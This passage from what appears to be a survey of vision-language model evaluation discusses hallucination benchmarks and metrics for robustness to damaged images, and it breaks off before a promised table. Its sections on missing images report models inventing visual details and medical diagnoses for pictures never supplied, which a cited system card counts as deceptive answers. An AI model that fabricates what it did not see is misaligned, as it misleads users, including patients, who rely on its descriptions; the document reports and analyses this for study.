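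|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) | 14.4 | 13.9 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7 (4) | 91.1 (12) | 13.6 | 13.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3 (7) | 89.8 (16) | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) | 2.7 | 2.9 |

POPE's old labels favored models that readily answered "yes". When a photograph showed a scooter and the label for "motorcycle" was "yes", a model that correctly answered "no" was marked wrong. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-78B's recall rose from 83.1% to 93.4%, because many of the "no" answers previously counted as misses were correct.

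The last two columns hardly change, however. Even with the original labels, InternVL2.5-26B affirmed absent objects more than three times as often as the 78-billion-parameter version, yet it had the best F1. F1 rewards finding objects that are present as well as not inventing absent ones. For someone who mainly cares about hallucination, the share of absent objects affirmed is the better measure, as long as recall is reported alongside it to reveal a model that always says "no".

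That share is less stable on the random variant alone, where InternVL2.5-26B's rate rose from 4.0% to 6.9% after the correction. Many of the added errors are probably cases like the scooter. Calling a scooter a motorcycle is closer to misreading the image than to inventing an object, but POPE can't distinguish between the two. The corrected test is still easy for good models, many of which answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly.

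### Separating habit from poor sight

A model may say that two lines are equally long because it misjudges their lengths, or because it recognises a famous optical illusion in which the lines are equal. HallusionBench (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate these causes by asking the same yes-or-no question under different conditions. If the question needs a picture, the benchmark asks it about an original and an edited version that changes the answer. If the model could answer from general knowledge, the benchmark compares its replies with and without a picture, such as a chart with altered figures.

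If someone edits the illusion so that one line really is longer and the model still answers that they are equal, it is probably relying on a training prior. If the model also gets the original wrong, or changes its answer in the wrong direction, a visual error is more likely. The test doesn't separate these causes perfectly, because a model that fails to detect the edit will also repeat its first answer. Large edits reduce this problem.

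The pairs also allow a stricter score, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every picture it comes with. Nguyen and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 44.1% on HallusionBench's single questions and 17.6% on the stricter measure, while Qwen2-VL-7B scored 55.0% and 26.4%. Guessing would give 50% on single questions and 25% on pairs, so neither model did much better than chance. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports higher single-question scores for newer small models, with 62.4% for Qwen3.5-0.8B and 70.4% for Qwen3.5-4B.

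Sun and colleagues also built a larger set of pairs from ordinary photographs. For each multiple-choice question, one model picked a wrong option that a single small edit could make true, such as changing the colour of a shirt. An image editor made the change, and another model checked that the correct answer had changed while the rest of the scene stayed the same. Of 5,079 candidate pairs, 2,959 remained, and 594 of these form the test. The last column below is the product of a model's accuracies on the original and edited images, which is the score it would get if its errors on the two were unrelated.

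| Model | Original right (%) | Edited right (%) | Both right (%) | Both right if errors were unrelated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 54.4 | 79.6 | 43.4 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 72.1 | 79.3 | 57.6 | 57.1 |

Sun and colleagues interpret the low figures for both versions as a sign that the models take shortcuts and don't rely on the relevant part of the picture. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A model that gave the same habitual answer to both versions would get at most one right, which would push the score below the last column. Questions that are hard in both versions would push it above. The scores almost match the last column, so both effects may be present. The models also did better on the edited pictures than on the originals, perhaps because the editing instructions ruled out tiny details. The test shows clearly that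 these models get many details of photographs wrong, but not that habit is the main reason.

### Questions about a picture that isn't there

Removing the image makes its role easier to see. If a user asks what type of fracture an X-ray shows but forgets to attach the X-ray, a good reply is to ask for it. Any description of a fracture can't be based on the missing image.

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions of this kind in 20 categories, from medicine to geography, and sent them to models without pictures or any warning. They counted a reply as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in tests of vision-language models, the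 rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

The invented details could be specific, such as a car's number plate or an expiry date. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. "Normal" was among its most common answers, but it named diseases more often overall, including heart attacks and melanoma, which would need urgent attention. If a photograph of someone's skin failed to upload, an app using the model might tell that person to see a surgeon.

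Asadi and colleagues distinguish hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real picture, from mirage, in which it invents the whole situation. The distinction is useful for finding the cause, but the result is much the same for the user, and both fit the definition of asserting something that no image supports.

Other tests have found much lower rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the pictures from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. GPT-5's reasoning version gave a deceptive answer 9% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. CMU Robotics Institute's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* describes a test that gave Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini medical questions with no image attached. In 82% of about 11,700 replies, the models declined to answer because the image was missing,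 and in 18% they invented a diagnosis.

The results don't necessarily contradict each other. OpenAI had trained GPT-5's reasoning version on requests with missing content, including missing images, and rewarded it for admitting it could not do the task. Some of the GPT models in the mirage test ran with reasoning switched off. The wording of the request also matters, as the jump to 90–100% shows. A single missing-image rate is therefore of little use for judging a model unless it is reported with the prompt and settings. All of these models also have newer successors.

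### Why ignoring the image costs so little

A model may score well on a vision-language benchmark without using the images. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models six well-known tests with the images removed, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, so many answers must be predictable from the wording of the questions.

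The 70–80% figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them. Asadi and colleagues point out that the score without images is larger than the 28.1 points the images added, but guessing among four options would give 25%. The text therefore added 22.9 points above guessing, less than the images did. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope pictures with five options, the text added more than the images, 23.8 points above guessing compared with 17.7.

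The researchers then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without seeing the image, which left about a quarter of each test. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The filter had kept the questions whose wording led the models to a wrong answer, and adding the image often didn't change that answer.

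Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the way models learn. Training penalises a model when it gives the right answer a low probability, and the total penalty is called the loss. Let $A$ be the answer, $V$ the image and $Q$ the question. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best possible model that uses it, and the difference is

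$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty about the answer, and the difference is how much of that uncertainty the image removes. Suppose the training data contains many questions about the colour of a banana, and the answer is yellow 95% of the time and green otherwise. The uncertainty without the image is only 0.29 bits, so a model that ignores the image loses at most that much per question. If half of the bananas were green, it would lose up to one bit.

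Ordinary training data also contains hardly any missing or mismatched images, so it doesn't teach the model how to handle them. The formula shows only that a model can ignore the image with little penalty, not that real models do so. But an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues supports the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B further on 3,000 ordinary questions with the right pictures. When given a blank or wrong picture, the model answered as if the picture were valid 45% of the time before this training and 96% of the time afterwards.

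### Swapped images and unanswerable questions

A hospital is more likely to attach the wrong patient's scan than a blank image, and the mistake is harder to notice because the wrong scan still looks like a valid one. Ahmed and colleagues therefore asked each question in four ways: with the right image, with a black rectangle, with a different image of the same kind, and with an image of another kind. Their main test has 1,000 questions from ten fields, including X-rays, documents and video frames.

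The ten open models tested answered between 45% and 88% of the questions with invalid pictures as if the pictures were valid. Larger size helped somewhat, with the rate falling from 45% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 28% for the 72-billion-parameter version. A model judged whether each reply was a mirage, meaning that it treated an invalid picture as valid. In a check of 420 replies, people agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts, so the real rates are probably lower.

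The researchers then taught the models to decline to answer when the picture was invalid. They paired the same questions with the right picture and with the three kinds of invalid picture. For an invalid picture, the correct reply was that it was blank or didn't show what the question was about. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a smaller set of 500 questions when some of these examples were left out.

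| Further training on | Blank, answered anyway (%) | Wrong picture of the same kind, answered anyway (%) | Picture of another kind, answered anyway (%) | Right picture, declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right pictures only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and blank | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and both kinds of wrong picture | 21.8 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 26.4 |
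| All four | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

A model that had learned to detect every blank image still answered more than 90% of questions paired with the wrong image. A good result on a missing-image test like OpenAI's may therefore not predict how a model handles swapped images. Training the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images didn't solve the problem either, since it still answered 77% of questions paired with invalid images.

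The last column shows how often the model declined questions that it could have answered from the right picture. After training on all four kinds, it declined more than a fifth of them, and this share varied a lot between training runs. In the main test, one run of InternVL3-8B cut the rate for invalid pictures from 71% to 3%, but the model then declined 44% of the valid ones and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. Telling the untrained Qwen model to abstain when the image didn't support an answer worked about as well against invalid pictures, with a rate of 7%, but it declined 38% of the valid ones. A model that declines everything would never hallucinate, so a test of declining has to include questions that can be answered from the picture.

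The hallucination rate for wrong pictures of the same kind may never reach zero. If the question is whether an X-ray shows a fracture, another patient's X-ray also has an answer, and the model cannot know that it belongs to someone else. Ahmed and colleagues tried to avoid such pairs and found only two likely cases among 3,000 in their training data. But the two people who checked the judge disagreed on 46 of 140 replies about same-kind pictures, compared with 13 of 140 for blank ones, so the right reply is often unclear.

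Earlier tests used other kinds of unanswerable questions. VizWiz includes questions that can't be answered from the picture, and Unsolvable Problem Detection shuffles the pictures and questions of an existing test so that they no longer match. AbstentionBench covers a wider range of questions that are vague, badly posed or impossible to answer. On that test, GPT-5's reasoning version recognised 53% of the cases where it should have abstained, and o3 recognised 44%. This improvement is small compared with the fall from 87% to 9% for missing charts, which suggests that learning to notice missing images doesn't make a model much better at recognising unanswerable questions in general.

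### Does longer reasoning help?

Writing out its reasoning may make a model more likely to detect that something is wrong with the image, but also more likely to describe things that aren't there. The evidence so far is mixed, and most of it is indirect.

The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45% of questions about invalid pictures, and 90% when instructed to answer directly, without explanation. The increase may have occurred because shorter replies left less room to say that the image was blank, or because the instruction implied that declining wasn't an option.

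OpenAI's comparison suggests that training matters more than whether a model reasons. Both o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5 think at length before they answer, but o3 invented answers about missing charts nearly ten times as often. Asadi and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy both with and without images. Without an image, the written reasoning often described visual details that supported the chosen answer, and it looked no different from reasoning about a real picture. Reasoning can evidently raise a model's score by helping it get more out of the wording of a question, without making better use of the image.

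Asking a model to reconsider has had small effects. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, a second model checked each answer and, if it seemed wrong, sent an emotional message meant to make the first model slow down. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE rose by 1.1 to 1.7 points. On HallusionBench it rose from 44.1% to 45.2%, and the stricter score for question pairs didn't change. Even these gains may be partly due to the second model choosing between the old and new answers.

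A better experiment would run one model with several limits on reasoning length, keep everything else the same, and measure what share of its claims about the picture are false. Counting replies with at least one false claim would automatically penalise long reasoning, for the same reason that $\text{CHAIR}_s$ penalises long captions.

### Do yes-or-no scores predict hallucination in free text?

Yes-or-no tests are easy to run and need no judge, but they may not show how much a model invents in a description. On POPE the model only has to check for an object the tester chose, whereas in a caption it chooses what to mention, and each word it writes makes some others more likely. After "a table set with a knife and", the word "fork" is probable even if the picture shows no fork.

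Wen and colleagues provide some evidence that the two kinds of error differ inside the model. They compared several ways of detecting hallucinations in three open models, both in POPE answers and in captions labelled with CHAIR. The table gives the AUROC for two of these methods, one based on the entropy of the model's token probabilities and the other on the share of attention that goes to the image.

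| Model | Entropy, POPE | Entropy, captions | Attention to image, POPE | Attention to image, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

On POPE, uncertainty was a better sign of a mistake than attention to the image for all three models. Attention was the better sign in captions, where the models often seem to have invented objects with little uncertainty. Wen and colleagues' own detector, which also hides the most relevant part of the image and measures how much the word's probability changes, scored between 0.83 and 0.87 on captions.

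Methods that reduce hallucination on one test don't always do so on another either. After Ahmed and colleagues' training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered far fewer questions about invalid pictures, but this improvement barely showed on HallusionBench, where its score rose from 56.2% to 56.7%. Chen and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5's predictions for an image with its predictions for a copy whose main content was hidden, then lowered the probability of words that stayed likely without that content. This raised the model's accuracy on POPE's random questions from 84.7% to 89.5%. It also removed the extra dogs and people from the caption of the painting, which is encouraging but is only one example.

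Showing convincingly whether POPE scores predict CHAIR scores would require both scores for many models on the same photographs, with captions of similar length. Until someone shows that the two are closely related, a good POPE score is evidence only that a model can check for a named object when asked. A user who wants reliable descriptions would do better to test the descriptions directly.

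## Robustness to damaged images

A vision-language model is robust to image corruption if it still answers questions correctly when a photograph is blurred, dark or heavily compressed. The damage must not change the right answer or hide what the question asks about. If a smudge covers a number plate, no model can read it, so a wrong answer is not evidence that the model lacks robustness.

### The average error in ImageNet-C

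Most tests of this kind follow ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019 for programs that classify photographs. Software damages each picture in ways that fall into four families: noise, blur, weather (such as fog and snow) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression). Every kind of damage comes in five severities. The tester adds up a model's error rates $E$ over the severities $s$ of one corruption $c$, divides by the same sum for a weak reference model, and averages over all $K$ corruptions:

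$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\frac{\sum_s E^{\text{model}}_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}}$$

This is the mean corruption error. A value below 100% means that the model makes fewer mistakes on damaged pictures than the reference does.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) reports the mean corruption error of nine vision-language models on MMBench, with Gemma-3-12B as the reference. Qwen3-VL-30B did best, at 62.9%. But its error rate on undamaged images was 9.3%, compared with Gemma's 14.7%, so it already made only 63% as many mistakes. Its score reflects higher accuracy, since damage increased its errors by about the same proportion as Gemma's. InternVL3.5-4B went from 93% of Gemma's errors on undamaged images to an average of 98.3% on damaged ones, which suggests slightly worse robustness. The mean corruption error is useful for choosing the model that will make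 the fewest mistakes, but it can't show how much a model's answers change when images are damaged unless the error rates on undamaged images are reported too.

### ChEF's score

Shi and colleagues wanted a score that compares each model with itself and allows for lucky guesses. Their Relative Robustness for Multi-Choice (RRM) is the share of a model's accuracy above chance that survives the damage:

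$$\text{RRM} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{corrupted}} - \text{acc}_{\text{chance}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{chance}}}$$

A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means that the damage has reduced the model to guessing. Suppose that damage lowers LLaVA's accuracy on ScienceQA from 46.55% to 43.45%. The loss is only 3.1 points, and the model keeps 93% of its raw accuracy. But guessing would earn 35.80% on this test, so

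$$\text{RRM} = \frac{43.45 - 35.80}{46.55 - 35.80} = \frac{7.65}{10.75} = 0.71$$

and the model has lost 29% of what it could do beyond guessing.

The RRM formula, like that of RIAM (ChEF's score for in-context learning), gives misleading scores for models that perform below chance. If image damage lowered Kosmos-2's accuracy on ScienceQA from 34.60% to 33.40%, its RRM would be 2, as though the damage had doubled its ability.

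Shi and colleagues found that robustness was a problem for most of their nine models, but their method makes it hard to identify the cause. Their software picks one change at random from each of ImageNet-C's four families, applies all four to the same picture at random severities, and then crops, resizes and rotates the result. They describe the changes as mild, and the crop keeps at least 90% of the picture, but seven mild changes together may still damage an image badly. The software also changes the wording of the question and the order of the options, so a low score could come from either the picture or the text.

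### How much the image contributes

Chance level is sometimes too low a floor. As the experiments with missing images showed, models can answer many questions from the text alone, and damage to the picture can't take those answers away. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran each test with the images removed and defined Visual Gain as the accuracy that the images add:

$$\text{VG} = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{no image}}$$

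Relative Corruption Error (RCE) is the share of this gain that a given kind of damage destroys:

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{VG}} \times 100\%$$

The researchers tested 49 kinds of change to the images. Forty-two come in three severities, and the other seven, such as flipping the picture, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. They applied these settings to 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro. They tested 11 open models with between 4 and 30 billion parameters, and their main results cover the nine that answer without first writing out their reasoning.

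The results for Qwen3-VL-4B show why the Visual Gain matters:

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with clean images (%) | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| Accuracy without images (%) | 40.2 | 24.4 |
| Visual Gain (points) | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Worst drop in any setting (points) | 26.3 | 7.4 |
| Worst drop as a share of Visual Gain (%) | 55 | 104 |

The worst damage lowered the score by more than three times as many points on MMBench as on MMMU-Pro. But the smaller drop on MMMU-Pro removed all the benefit the model had gained from the images. RRM would not show this. Guessing among ten options scores about 10%, so by RRM the model kept about two thirds of its ability on MMMU-Pro, even though it could have got all of that from the text alone.

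An RCE above 100% means the model did worse with the damaged picture than with no picture. Saxena and colleagues call such damage "truly adversarial", but that is too strong here, because the difference between a drop of 7.4 points and a gain of 7.1 is only one or two questions.

Small gains are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-VL-4B's RCE on MMMU-Pro averaged −6.8% over all 133 settings, meaning it did slightly better on damaged images than on clean ones. Saxena and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model hardly relies on the images in that benchmark. They may be right, but every setting is compared with the same clean run. If the model scored low on that run by chance, most of the 133 settings would look like improvements.

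A model can also look robust because it makes poor use of the information in its visual encoder. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared the written answers of some older models with this information, which it measured by training a simple classifier to name the object in a photograph from the encoder's vectors. Noise, blur and snow lowered the classifier's accuracy on BLIP-2's vectors from 98.0% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of BLIP-2's written answers barely changed, going from 38.0% to 38.2%. The vectors had lost some information, but the written answers had used too little of it for the loss to affect their accuracy. LLaVA-NEXT, by contrast, named 94.1% of the objects correctly on clean photographs and lost 6.8 points on damaged ones.

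Better models may therefore show bigger drops because they start from higher scores. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons before answering scored 50.0% on MMMU-Pro with undamaged images, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary version. Its worst drop was 23.1 points, compared with 9.0 for the ordinary version, which left the two with almost the same scores under their worst damage, 26.9% and 26.2%. Comparing only the drops would suggest that reasoning made the model far more fragile, even though the reasoning version was at least as accurate both with undamaged images and under the worst damage.

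### Mild damage that hurts and severe damage that doesn't

Saxena and colleagues' most striking result is that damage that looks severe to a person may hardly affect a model. Glass blur scatters neighbouring pixels, like a view through frosted glass. At its mildest level, it lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points. Darkening the pictures to a tenth of their brightness lowered the scores by an average of only 1.6 points. The 1.6-point figure may be too low, since a separate breakdown gives a loss of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models. Even so, those three models lost more from the mild glass blur (7.0 points), and they lost only 0.3 points from strong JPEG compression.

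The researchers conclude that visual severity is a poor guide to difficulty. This is true, but partly because "low" and "high" severity aren't comparable across different kinds of damage. Each kind has three separately chosen levels, and there is no common scale for comparing a low level of glass blur with a high level of darkness.

Darkening also removes less information than it appears to. If software divides every pixel value by ten, the picture looks almost black to a person, but the pixel values keep most of the pattern. In Ferdous's experiment with food photographs, darkness combined with added noise did far more harm and pushed Qwen2-VL-2B slightly below chance. That model is smaller than any of the nine here, but the noise probably explains much of the difference, because it can hide the faint contrasts left in a dark picture. Ferdous's test is also more realistic, since real photographs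 taken in poor light are usually noisy.

Glass blur hurt the Qwen models less as its severity level rose. They lost 7.0 points at the low level, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the high one. According to the published settings, only the width of the blur changes between levels. A wider blur may smooth over the scattered pixels and undo some of the damage, which would make the "high" level the mildest.

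Across the 42 graded kinds of damage, the drop failed to grow steadily with severity in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues argue that this reflects the models' real behaviour, because their software damages each picture the same way every time. But chance still affects the results, because there are only a few hundred questions. If severity made no difference, three drops would come in random order and fail to grow steadily five times out of six. Most drops on MMMU-Pro were small, so chance alone could explain many of the failures there.

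### Has the right answer changed?

Saxena and colleagues describe nine vision-language models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Enlarging the picture sixfold lowered every model's MMBench score more than any other change, by 26 to 34 points. Elastic distortion, which warps the picture like a rubber sheet, lowered scores by 23 to 29 points at its strongest. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3 points on average, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9.

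Some of these losses may come from the test rather than the models. If a question asks which side of the sofa a dog is on, mirroring the picture changes the answer from left to right. The test keeps the original answer, so a model that reads the mirrored picture correctly is marked wrong. Inverting the colours causes the same problem for a question about the colour of a car. Inversion lowered scores by 10.1 points on MMBench, which has many questions about what is visible, but by only 1.4 on MMMU-Pro. The researchers infer that perception depends on absolute colours and reasoning does not, but a test that marks correct descriptions of the altered colours as wrong would produce the same pattern. Removing the questions whose answers change, or updating their answers, would show how much of the loss is due to the models.

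The enlargement result is also puzzling because making a picture bigger doesn't remove anything from it. A loss of 30 points would be easier to understand if the software then cropped the enlarged picture to its original size, leaving only 1/36 of the scene. The published settings list the enlargement factor and the use of interpolation to fill in the new pixels, but not whether the picture is cropped afterward.

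Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is how visual encoders work. Warping or resampling changes what each image patch contains, while a change in brightness preserves the shapes inside it. They didn't test this explanation. Chandhok and colleagues offer some evidence against a general weakness to spatial changes. When they cut photographs into pieces and shuffled the pieces, LLaVA-NEXT's accuracy at naming objects fell only from 67.5% to 65.2%. When they reduced the photographs to outlines, it fell to 52.4%. Naming an object may need less spatial information than answering the questions in MMBench, and LLaVA-NEXT is an older model, so both results can be right.

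### Average and worst-case drops

Most damage lowers accuracy only slightly. Among the mild settings on MMBench, 80% of the combinations of model and damage lowered accuracy by no more than one point. The average drop over the 133 settings is therefore small for every model, even though every model's accuracy falls sharply in its worst setting. The table gives the average and worst drops on MMBench for five of the nine models, with average drops calculated from the published RCE and Visual Gain. The last column is the share of settings in which a model lost more than a tenth of its clean accuracy.

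| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average drop (points) | Worst drop (points) | Severe failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 1.7 | 29.4 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 1.9 | 26.3 | 3.8 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 2.1 | 33.9 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 2.8 | 32.1 | 8.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 3.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 |

Molmo2-8B had the third-smallest average drop of the nine models but the largest worst-case drop. Which figure matters depends on how often the worst damage occurs in practice. If a hospital's software resizes every scan before passing it to the model, a weakness to resizing affects every patient, and an average that includes snow and fog is irrelevant.

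The average also depends on which settings the testers chose to include. Thirty of the 133 settings are graded changes to colour and tone, which models mostly tolerate well. A test with fewer of these and more kinds of warping would show a larger average drop for the same models. The worst case avoids this problem but depends on a single setting, in this case the enlargement whose details are unclear.

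Results for particular kinds of damage are often more useful than either summary. For example, strong shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in poor light, lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the InternVL models' by 12.4, but the Qwen models' by only 5.1, so a buyer who expects grainy pictures has a clear reason to prefer Qwen.

### When the answer stays the same

A drop in accuracy can hide how many answers changed, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. When Saxena and colleagues severely damaged the images in MMMU-Pro, the models they tested went from right to wrong on 4.5% of the questions and from wrong to right on 2.8%. Accuracy fell by less than two points, although the correctness of more than 7% of the answers changed. Even when a model's answer stays the same, its confidence in that answer may fall sharply.

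Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test called BENCH-C to measure how image damage affects these models. They damaged the pictures for 849 multiple-choice questions in 19 ways at five severities, and compared the probabilities that 13 open models gave to the answer options before and after the damage.

Their score starts with the gap between a model's confidence $c$ in its chosen option and whether that option is right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$):

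$$C = |\,y - c\,|$$

It also uses the entropy $S$ of the option probabilities, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means an even spread. With $\Delta$ for the change from the clean to the damaged picture, and $[x]_+$ for $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the Robustness Alignment Score is

$$\text{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

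The first term is the main one. The second adds a penalty if a model's gap has grown while its probabilities have become more concentrated. The third counts a smaller gap as less of an improvement if the probabilities have become more spread out.

Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.85 on the clean picture and 0.55 on the damaged one. Its answer and accuracy don't change, but its gap grows from 0.15 to 0.45, so its RAS is −0.30. Suppose another model chooses the same wrong option both times, with a confidence of 0.40 on the clean picture and 0.80 on the damaged one, and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other three options. Its accuracy doesn't change either, but its gap grows by 0.40 and its entropy falls by 0.44, so its RAS is −0.40 − 0.40 × 0.44 = −0.58.

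The first example shows a weakness of RAS. It counts a loss of confidence as damage whenever the answer is right, even though a well-calibrated model should become less confident if a worse picture makes it more likely to be wrong. The gap $C$ also rewards overconfidence, unlike the Brier score, which squares the gap. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated, and its average gap is 0.48. If it always gave a confidence of 1.00, its average gap would shrink to 0.40. Sui and colleagues say that $C$ does not measure calibration in the usual sense, so a low RAS shouldn't be read as poor calibration.

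### Can damage raise accuracy?

Sui and colleagues report that mild damage can raise accuracy while making the probabilities a model assigns to its answers less reliable. For example, suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Slight damage turns three wrong answers right and two right answers wrong, so accuracy rises by one point. But confidence in the 58 answers that stay right falls from 0.90 to 0.80. If the five changed answers have the average RAS values that the researchers found for such changes, and the other 37 wrong answers stay as they were, the overall RAS is about −0.06.

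However, their published averages show no such gain for any model. All 13 lost accuracy over the full set of damaged pictures, from 4.0 points for Falcon2 to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL, so any improvements must be limited to particular kinds or levels of damage. Saxena and colleagues also saw a few gains from mild changes, such as slightly altered brightness or a little noise. These gains were at most 0.2 points on MMBench and under half a point on MMMU-Pro, and the team sensibly drew no strong conclusions from them.

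The breakdown by type of answer is more informative:

| Clean picture | Damaged picture | Share of all cases (%) | Mean RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9 | −0.019 |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0 | −0.709 |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8 | 0.462 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2 | −0.021 |

Image damage corrected two answers for every five it spoiled. Some corrections are inevitable when damage makes answers more random. A model guessing among four options would correct a quarter of its wrong answers. The gains on questions a model first got wrong also grew with severity, alongside much larger losses on those it first got right. Sui and colleagues interpret these corrections as instability, which seems right because heavier blur is unlikely to make images easier to interpret.

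RAS detects some changes that accuracy misses, but they are small. When each group's mean is weighted by its share of the answers, those that stayed right or stayed wrong contribute only about a fifth of the overall RAS. The rest comes from changes that accuracy already detects. The 13 models also rank nearly the same by RAS as by lost accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so RAS adds little to the drop in accuracy when choosing between them. It is more useful for finding individual questions on which a model has become confident in a wrong answer.

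How the loss is expressed makes a bigger difference, because it can change which model looks more robust. Emu3's accuracy fell from 35.2% to 31.1%, and Qwen2.5-VL's fell from 66.7% to 55.2%. Emu3 therefore kept more of its clean accuracy, 88% compared with 83%. But if guessing earns 25%, as it would with four options per question, Qwen2.5-VL kept more of its accuracy above chance, 72% compared with 60%.

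### What choosing sensitive questions does

The questions in BENCH-C are not typical. Sui and colleagues began with 4,000 questions from six existing tests and had three small models answer them on damaged pictures. For each question and kind of damage, let $\pi_k$ be the share of the five severities at which a model chose option $k$. With $K$ options, the question's score is

$$G = \frac{K}{K-1}\Bigl(1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k^2\Bigr)$$

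The score is 0 if a model chooses A at all five severities, and 0.64 if it chooses A three times and B twice among four options. The researchers kept the 1,750 questions on which all three models changed their answers at least once. They then selected 849 of these by combining each question's average score with a measure of how much it differed from those already picked.

Leaving out 3,151 of the original 4,000 questions saves effort, because a question that every model answers the same way under any damage can't show which model is more robust. But it also makes damage look more harmful than it usually is. The average loss over the 13 models was 7.2 points on the remaining questions. If damage had no effect on the omitted questions, the loss over all 4,000 would be only 1.5 points. The true figure is presumably higher, since some of the omitted questions must be affected too. Sui and colleagues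 state that their test doesn't estimate how often failures occur in normal use.

The selection also shifts the test towards maps, charts and web pages, where small details matter, and towards questions on which a small model already had low confidence. When a model has low confidence, its answer changes easily, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the selection probably increases the number of lucky corrections as well as failures.

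The score also misses some effects of damage because it compares the answers on the five damaged versions only with each other, not with the answer on the clean picture. If the mildest blur changes a model's answer and stronger blur makes no further difference, the question scores 0 for blur, even though blur changed the answer.

The selection otherwise holds up well. None of the three small models used for it is among the 13 tested, so no model was tested on questions chosen for its own mistakes. Repeating the selection without one of the three kept between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions. The 13 models' answers to the selected questions also wavered about as much as the small models' answers had.

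Testers choose which kinds of image damage to include, as well as which questions. Chandhok and colleagues left out many common corruptions because earlier work had found that vision-language models cope with them, and tested only kinds that cause more trouble. Their average losses are therefore a poor guide to how models handle damaged photographs in general.

### Damage to scientific diagrams

One blurred bond in a chemistry diagram can change the answer. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested seven models on two sets of chemistry questions and one set of mathematics questions. It blurred the images, lowered their contrast, rotated them by up to 20 degrees and cropped them, each at four strengths. A separate experiment cut away increasing amounts of the image from one side. The table shows accuracy on the chemistry questions from ScienceQA.

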